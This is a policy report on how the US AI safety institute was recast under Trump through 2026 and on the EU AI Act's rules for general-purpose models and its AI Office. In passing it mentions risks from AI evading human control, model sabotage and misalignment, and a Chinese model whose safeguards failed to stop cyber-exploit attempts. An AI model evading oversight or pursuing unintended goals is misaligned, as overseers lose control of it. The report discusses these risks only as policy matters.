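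Later that week Trump signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. Some effects of the revocation were therefore immediate, but much of the rest depended on the review.

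| Part of Biden's AI policy | Position when Trump took office | What Trump's first actions did |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers of the most powerful models | The department had proposed a rule in September 2024 but not finished it | Ended Biden's instruction and froze the unfinished rule |
| Reporting by cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | The department had proposed a rule in January 2024 but not finished it | Ended Biden's instruction and froze the unfinished rule |
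| Finished work, such as NIST's guide to generative AI risks | Published | Left it available, subject to review |
| White House guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | In effect | Gave the budget director 60 days to revise it |
| The October 2024 national security memorandum | In effect | Left it in place and ordered a separate review within 45 days |
| The institute and its agreements with companies | Operating | Left them in place |

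The compulsory parts of Biden's programme were the most vulnerable. Reporting duties required formal rules, with a published proposal and a period for public comment, and the department had completed neither rule when Biden left office. The institute's agreements needed only the signatures of two willing companies, which had their own reasons to continue. Because the institute's approach was voluntary, it had no power over developers, but it also had no rules that could be frozen.

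The institute's legal position explains why it outlived the order, but not why it lasted after that. The new commerce secretary could have closed it with one more decision, and early in 2025 many observers expected him to.

### Departures and threatened cuts

Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, left at the start of the year to run a private standards organisation, and Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February. On 19 February news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

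The plan was to target people on probation, which for American civil servants usually means their first year in a job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Its quick founding, rather than its legal basis or mission, had left it exposed, since an older unit of the same size would have had far fewer probationary staff.

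The expected closure did not happen. A week later, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that technical staff might be spared, an exemption that would cover everyone at the institute. The institute was still examining the national security risks of frontier models, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. Some Republican senators, including Young, were resisting deep cuts at NIST.

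Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had also given some reason to expect that he would continue the institute's work. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised NIST's scientists. He said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI based on standards, like the US approach to cybersecurity, and this was close to what the institute already did.

The institute's allies in Congress hesitated. Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, reported that Obernolte intended to reintroduce the bill, but he had not done so by the end of February. Young was waiting to see what the administration wanted and was open to changing the institute to match. Cruz, who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, supported Trump's effort to redirect AI policy. His spokesman said committee Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion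 that AI is 'unsafe.'"

### The recasting of 3 June 2025

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like Raimondo, he used a department press release that cited the president's direction. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce) describes the centre's tasks in enough detail to compare them with the institute's.

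| Subject | The institute, 2023 to 2024 | The centre, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Within NIST | Within NIST | Kept |
| Contact with companies | The government's main contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Model evaluations | A range of risks, including dangers to national security and public safety | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons | Kept, with a narrower focus |
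| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Security and voluntary industry standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing which content is authentic | Not listed | Removed |
| Outside researchers | Testing environments, and work with universities and civil society | Not listed | Removed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not listed in the founding announcement | Evaluation of rivals' systems, including a search for hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
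| Other countries | Cooperation with allied institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and US dominance of international standards | Redirected |

The centre kept most of the institute's work with companies, and the government used nearly the same words for both bodies. A White House fact sheet from October 2024, archived by the American Presidency Project, described the institute as industry's "primary port of contact" in government. Lutnick's department described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact".

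The practical effect of the removals is hard to judge. The founding announcement had given the institute three specific tasks, one of which was to work on standards for identifying AI-generated content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* recalled that Kelly had emphasised watermarking, which embeds hidden marks in such content, in March 2024. But other parts of NIST could continue work on a subject that the centre had dropped. NIST also kept its statutory duties, including the one on testing for bias. The department did not immediately respond when CIO Dive asked how the old and new bodies differed.

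The risks covered by the American institute changed more than those covered by the British one, because Kyle had kept loss of control within his institute's remit. Biden's order had listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models. The statement from Lutnick's department did not mention it, although the phrase "such as" left room for the centre to study it. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks suggested a focus on dangers that evaluators could already measure. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's former name.

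The international task changed the most. The founders had wanted the institute to align its work with similar bodies abroad, starting with Britain's, while the centre's job was to represent American interests against foreign rules. Because Lutnick dropped or redirected work that the founders had assigned, the June 2025 change counts as a reversal of part of the institute's mission as well as a recasting.

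Lutnick gave two reasons. The first was that evaluating American and foreign AI systems and finding threats in them would strengthen the economy and national security. This broadly fits the list of tasks. The second was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This describes the institute poorly, because it had no power to regulate and worked through voluntary agreements with companies. It fits the reporting duties in Biden's order somewhat better, but Trump had revoked that order more than four months earlier.

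Trade groups welcomed the change. The Business Software Alliance said it looked forward to sharing its experience with the centre. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and urged the administration to work with Congress to get NIST and the centre enough resources. The council had helped lead the campaign to make the old institute permanent, so its response suggests that companies cared less about the word "safety" than about having a competent government partner, which also put few demands on them.

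Critics thought the new name reflected a deeper change. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a move from a vision of AI governance based on long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. The Congressional Research Service later described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

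The comparison of missions supports part of Carvao's argument, since Lutnick's list has much more about competition with rivals and less about outside researchers and the public. The list does not fully support Carvao's claim that innovation and speed came "above all", because the centre would still test for some of the most dangerous capabilities. Companies could also submit models voluntarily under agreements with the centre, much as they could with the institute.

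The centre also inherited the institute's practical problems. Proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the loss of senior staff had raised doubts about how much the agency could do. A week after the announcement, Burkhardt (2025) told NIST's advisory committee in *NIST Announcements* that the centre would stay within the agency and work with its other laboratories. Burkhardt was NIST's acting director, and six of the seven officials on his list of leadership changes held acting posts.

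## The American centre in 2026: more agreements, fewer publications and no permanent head

In 2026 the American centre signed testing agreements with three more leading AI companies. That year the White House reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models. By November it had no permanent head and still had no statutory basis.

### New tasks and three more companies

In July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick recast the institute, the White House gave the new centre tasks in its AI Action Plan, a policy document with no legal force of its own. One was to work with AI companies to evaluate their leading models for national security risks. Another, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) later quoted in a letter to Lutnick, was to study whether leading Chinese models follow Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and censorship, and to publish its evaluations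 "as appropriate". The phrase left the executive to decide whether to publish. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to help the centre deliver the plan.

The centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. According to NIST, the centre also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems when agencies buy them.

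On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of companies with agreements from two to five. The new agreements allow the centre to evaluate each company's models before and after public release and to do related research. The department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

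Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. New AI capabilities were probably part of the reason. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported in April that Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because of its potentially dangerous hacking abilities.

The new agreements are voluntary, like the old ones. The first two did not provide for making test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, without explanation, the department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements. The testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer that it was still examining frontier models.

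### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it gave the job to Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

According to press reports, Burns had already started. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

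The Commerce Department's account was milder. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post and on who decided to replace him. The department did not explain why it changed its mind so quickly. The dispute with Anthropic makes the press account of the motive plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Either way, the administration needed nobody else's approval, because no statute protects the director.

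Fall stayed for three months. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, and an official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In April, however, a spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and had not mentioned a time limit, at least in the statement Mitchell quoted.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only three weeks earlier, and he continued to run that agency, which has thousands of employees. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

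### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump gave other parts of the government the leading role in assessing the most capable models, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government networks and essential services against cyberattacks. But it also gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for examining frontier models.

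These agencies must develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. Participation is voluntary for developers, and Trump specified that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

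The order does not mention the centre. It requires the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and other officials on the system, but it does not require the NSA's director to consult the secretary or NIST's director on which models qualify.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that some of this resembles the Biden order that Trump had revoked. But Biden required companies to report based on training compute, while Trump invites them to share models that score highly enough on a test of cyber capabilities. A threshold based on measured capability is less prone to drift, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check where the threshold is or whether officials have moved it.

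The research service also noted that the order provides no new money and does not define a covered frontier model. It said that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It added that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

The centre formally lost nothing, because its mission is to lead unclassified evaluations and Trump's order created a classified process alongside them. This is an example of layering. The order still probably made the centre less important, since agencies with far more money and influence now had their own route to the same companies. Transformer noted, though, that the centre was reportedly going to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on.

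### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre as national security concerns grew. The administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The order contains no such instruction, so the public evidence for the halt comes from press reports and members of Congress who objected to it.

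Security is a reasonable argument for publishing less. A report on how well a model can break into computers, or on which of its safeguards fail, could help attackers choose a model and a method. It could also show foreign governments what American evaluators can detect. The British institute withholds some results because they are sensitive.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican critic of the halt, accepted part of this argument. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he told two White House officials that rivals might steal American technology, or disrupt American systems with malicious prompts and corrupted training data. He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity, but thought the NSA and the centre should work together. He also asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

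Budd's first main reason was that published findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests. The second was that they serve American interests in the competition with China, because the centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, cited a report that the centre had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The administration had asked for this work in its Action Plan a year earlier. Khanna wanted the department to justify the halt, and the changes of director, by 1 September.

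The security argument is a weak answer to Khanna's complaint, because attackers gain almost nothing from learning that a Chinese chatbot avoids questions about Chinese politics. The argument is stronger for the cyber capabilities of American models, but even there it is a better reason to remove dangerous details from reports than to withhold the reports altogether.

The halt was also incomplete. In July the centre and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the reported halt.

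The centre has also continued to issue guidance. It has published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do without it. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

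These later publications cover Chinese models and general methods, not the models of American companies. Transformer found that the companies' safety documents that credited the British institute with finding vulnerabilities listed none found by the American centre. The centre's much smaller staff may also help explain this.

If the press reports are accurate, the halt counts as a partial reversal. Members of Congress from both parties had to find out from newspapers what had happened.

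### A third name and an informal line to the White House

By November the centre had its third name in three years. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on its website. The change followed an executive order to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. NIST last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, so it probably renamed the centre around then.

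The centre's mission stayed nearly the same, so this change was neither a reversal nor a recasting. The list of tasks on the centre's page closely follows Lutnick's list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in who directs the centre's work may matter more. In the autumn Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 5 October, in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

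A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the AP did not specify which office. The centre officially remained part of NIST.

Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

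Events earlier in the year support the second view to some extent, because the centre's distance from the White House had not given it much influence. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre was only peripherally involved in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended largely on people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

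It had not given the centre much independence either. According to press accounts, the White House had already removed one director and stopped publications before anyone mentioned the new reporting line. The British institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, but it did so through a public reorganisation, had a permanent director and continued to publish. The American arrangement is harder to judge. Unless the centre publishes its assessments, outsiders cannot see when the White House ignores or contradicts them, so they cannot tell whether the centre has become more influential or more obedient.

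There was no sign of extra money by November. The Associated Press put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had another $5 million for the year, which was part of a temporary loan.

### The 2026 codification bill

The centre had more support in Congress than at any time since its founding. Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues (2026) introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in the House on 18 June, and the science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had also sponsored the unsuccessful House bill of 2024.

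Recasting the institute may have made this easier. In 2024 and early 2025, some Republicans had objected to it because Biden had created it and because it focused on safety. The 2026 bill would write into law a body that Trump's own commerce secretary had shaped, and would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. However, the committee vote does not show whether the bill would have support in the Senate, where the 2024 effort failed.

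The committee disagreed mainly about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide, so the bill could pass without increasing the centre's funding.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer traced the $20 million to a procedural rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte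 also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired on special pay terms.

The bill would protect some parts of the centre much better than others. The table follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), to which the committee then added three small amendments.

| Subject | What the bill would put into law | What it would leave open |
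|---|---|---|
| Existence | The commerce secretary must establish the centre within NIST | The law would expire after five years |
| Mission | A list of duties, including evaluations of American and foreign systems | The director, in coordination with other agencies, would define which systems are covered |
| Leadership | The secretary must appoint a qualified director within three months | The secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
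| Publication | Anything published would go through NIST's internal review, where practicable | The director would decide whether to publish any evaluation |
| Access to models | A process for voluntary agreements with developers | Companies could refuse, and the centre would have no power to regulate them |
| Place in government | The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the president's security and science advisers | The president could ignore the advice |
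| Money | Permission to spend $20 million a year, and an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals | Congress would still decide the actual amount each year |

If the bill became law, only Congress could abolish the centre before the law expired. The commerce secretary could not drop the evaluation of American models from the centre's mission, as Lutnick did with work on AI-generated content in 2025. This stability might help the centre recruit staff.

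But the bill would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The secretary could still have replaced Burns after four days. The three-month deadline for appointing a director might have sped up the search for Fall's successor, though the bill sets no penalty for missing it. The White House could still have asked for informal reports, and a director under pressure from it could still have decided not to publish.

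The committee also weakened the bill's provisions on publishing. The first draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the centre helped develop. The later version dropped this requirement. Both versions made publishing evaluations optional.

The list of risks remained close to Lutnick's. The bill emphasises threats such as model tampering, model theft and ways around safeguards, along with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Foushee, 2026) proposed adding sabotage by models and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It also covered child safety. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, withdrew it, but the House Science Committee accepted another amendment that would have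 the centre assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. This would bring part of the concern about loss of control back into the centre's work.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also drafted a much larger bill that would write the centre into law, with $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That draft was far more controversial than the bill on the centre alone because it would also override many state AI laws.

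The smaller bill does not appear to have moved since the committee's vote on 25 June, the latest action listed in the legislative tracker in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). There is no record of a vote by the full House as of 6 December. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

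## The EU's late-added rules for general-purpose models and its AI Office

AI companies can legally refuse to work with the British and American institutes, but they have binding duties in the European Union, which has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. These duties are part of the AI Act, which *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) described as the first binding law in the world to cover AI across all industries.

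The Act took more than three years to make, but legislators added the chapter on general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) late in the process. They drafted its most important clauses in the last weeks before they reached a deal in December 2023. Despite this haste, the chapter has a strong legal basis, which the British and American institutes lack.

### What the 2021 proposal left out

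The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses and set strict requirements for high-risk systems, those whose errors can harm people's safety or rights, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

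A model built for no particular use did not fit this scheme. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that the proposal had no specific requirements for generative AI. A company that trained a model for others to build on would only have had to cooperate with the firms that turned it into a product. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the drafting history, the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images or text.

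The Council, which represents the national governments, at first made this gap explicit. Slovenia held the Council's six-month presidency in late 2021, and its draft, quoted in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, provided that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the Act. France took over in 2022 and instead proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses.

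The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The timing was a coincidence, since the provisions on general-purpose systems had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The governments kept the French idea but left the Commission to decide later, after a detailed impact assessment, how the high-risk rules should apply to these systems. This avoided an argument between governments whose views were diverging. It also let developers escape the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

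The European Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models directly into the law. Developers would have to look for and reduce the risks their models posed to people, their rights, the environment or democratic institutions, and involve independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they used for training.

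The Council wanted to regulate systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models whatever their use. Neither proposed a separate category for the most powerful models or a compute threshold.

### Three weeks in late 2023

Spain, which held the presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise that would place extra duties on the most powerful models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy rejected this. In their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself, and opposed both "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division into two tiers.

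They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct, but only after an impact assessment. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of Europe's few developers of such models, had pressed for lighter rules.

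Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn. It also reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said three days earlier that the deadlock might end if the rules were left to later Commission decisions instead of being set in the law, although he did not want to delegate them in this way.

The negotiators had little time. They had scheduled their final round of talks for 6 December, Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and voters would elect a new Parliament in the summer. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* warned that a dispute at this stage could seriously delay the whole Act or prevent it from passing. The Commission offered a weaker text that kept the tiers, but a meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models.

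The next day, eight days before the final talks, the Spanish presidency sent the national ambassadors a draft chapter. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains most of the structure of today's rules, including the category of models with "systemic risk", a compute threshold, codes of practice, a scientific panel and exclusive enforcement by the Commission. The draft was unfinished. Its articles had letters instead of numbers, one definition was a placeholder to "be added later", and the maximum fine was "[X]%" of turnover. The presidency was still asking governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models.

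The final talks began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the first break. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models in that session. They reached a deal on the whole Act on Friday 8 December, after more than 32 hours of talks that left them exhausted, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*.

Several of the draft's main provisions changed before the Act became law.

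| Subject | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Number of business users in the EU | A second threshold, at 10,000 | One of several criteria the Commission can use to designate a model |
| How the Commission changes the compute threshold | Implementing act, on which a committee of national officials votes | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
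| Duty to evaluate models | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Legal effect of following an approved code of practice | The Commission presumes that the developer complies | The developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but without that presumption |
| Maximum fine | Blank | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, since the duties were in the law itself and carried fines. But France, Germany and Italy also got part of what they wanted, because most models have only light duties and developers can meet even the heavier ones by following a code they help to write.

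The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about eight months after its rules on systemic risk were drafted. Those rules were established quickly, even though the Act as a whole was not.

### Two tiers and the 10²⁵ threshold

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

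Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The duties also apply to American companies that want to sell in the EU (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*).

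Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a model belongs to the higher tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

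Developers often keep the training compute of their models secret, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

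| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below the threshold |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost four times the threshold |

The larger model has the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The presumption would not have applied to it under the November draft's threshold of 10²⁶, so the change made in the last days of negotiation determined its tier. The estimate for the smaller model would also slightly exceed 10²⁵ if its developer kept it at the same size but trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

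The justification for the EU's threshold is thin. Negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10²⁶ as an example of a simple test for potentially dangerous models, and Biden used the same figure in his executive order that October. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* found it unclear how the EU's lower number related to dangerous capabilities. The Commission later gave a mainly practical explanation. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. Training a model at that level then cost an estimated tens of millions of euros.

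Because the threshold is fixed, it is likely to miss some highly capable models as training becomes more efficient. It can also cover models far behind the best, because more companies will be able to train models above it as computing gets cheaper. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does change with the technology, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

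### What the Commission can change without a new law

Legislators expected some of this and let the Commission adjust parts of the chapter. They kept other parts for themselves.

| Part of the rules | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The 10²⁵ threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | The Commission, by delegated act |
| Which individual models below the threshold count as having systemic risk | The Commission, by decision |
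| The code of practice | The AI Office, independent experts and companies, without legislation |
| Guidelines on whom the rules cover | The Commission alone |
| The organisation of the AI Office | The Commission alone |
| The two tiers, the duties, the exemption for research, the maximum fine and the dates of application | Parliament and the Council, in a new law that the Commission must propose |

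A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. Either institution can block the rule by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the rule takes effect. This process is much quicker than amending the Act.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original figure, two years after the Act came into force. Legislators amended other parts of the Act that year, postponing its high-risk rules, but did not change the threshold.

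### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office on 24 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political deal and before the Act was law. It did so by its own decision, which needed no vote in Parliament or the Council. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) states that it had to take effect "as a matter of urgency" so that preparations could start, and that the Commission might revise it once the Act was adopted.

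Like the British and American institutes, the AI Office is a unit inside an existing department, the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology. Its first officials came from that directorate, and its money came from an existing EU programme for digital technology. Parliament had wanted an independent EU body with its own legal personality, which would have taken longer to set up and been harder to reorganise.

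The office investigates possible breaches of the rules, but under the decision it must also support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. A future Commission that cared more about these goals than about enforcement could shift staff towards them without changing the law.

Even so, the European arrangement is better protected than the British or American one. The Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the office. The Commission could rename the office, split it up or move it to another directorate as easily as the British government moved its institute, but it could not abolish the powers or release companies from their duties.

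By June 2026 the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of Parliament who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

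The British institute, which does not enforce any rules, had more than a hundred technical experts a few months later. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of jobs, but the EU seems to have stronger powers and fewer specialists to use them.

Outside experts fill part of the gap. On 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began, the Commission appointed the scientific panel proposed in the 2023 draft (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Its 60 members, most of whom work at universities, include Yoshua Bengio. They serve for two years and can formally alert the office to systemic risks. The 2023 draft's membership conditions require them to be independent of AI companies, which matters because the office depends on their advice about which models are dangerous.

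### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad. For example, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or how low a risk must be. For most products, European standards bodies write such details. The legislators did not expect the standards to be ready in time, so they let companies rely on a code of practice in the meantime.

Independent experts drafted the code in a process organised by the AI Office, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) wrote in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the code had been at the centre of heated discussions.

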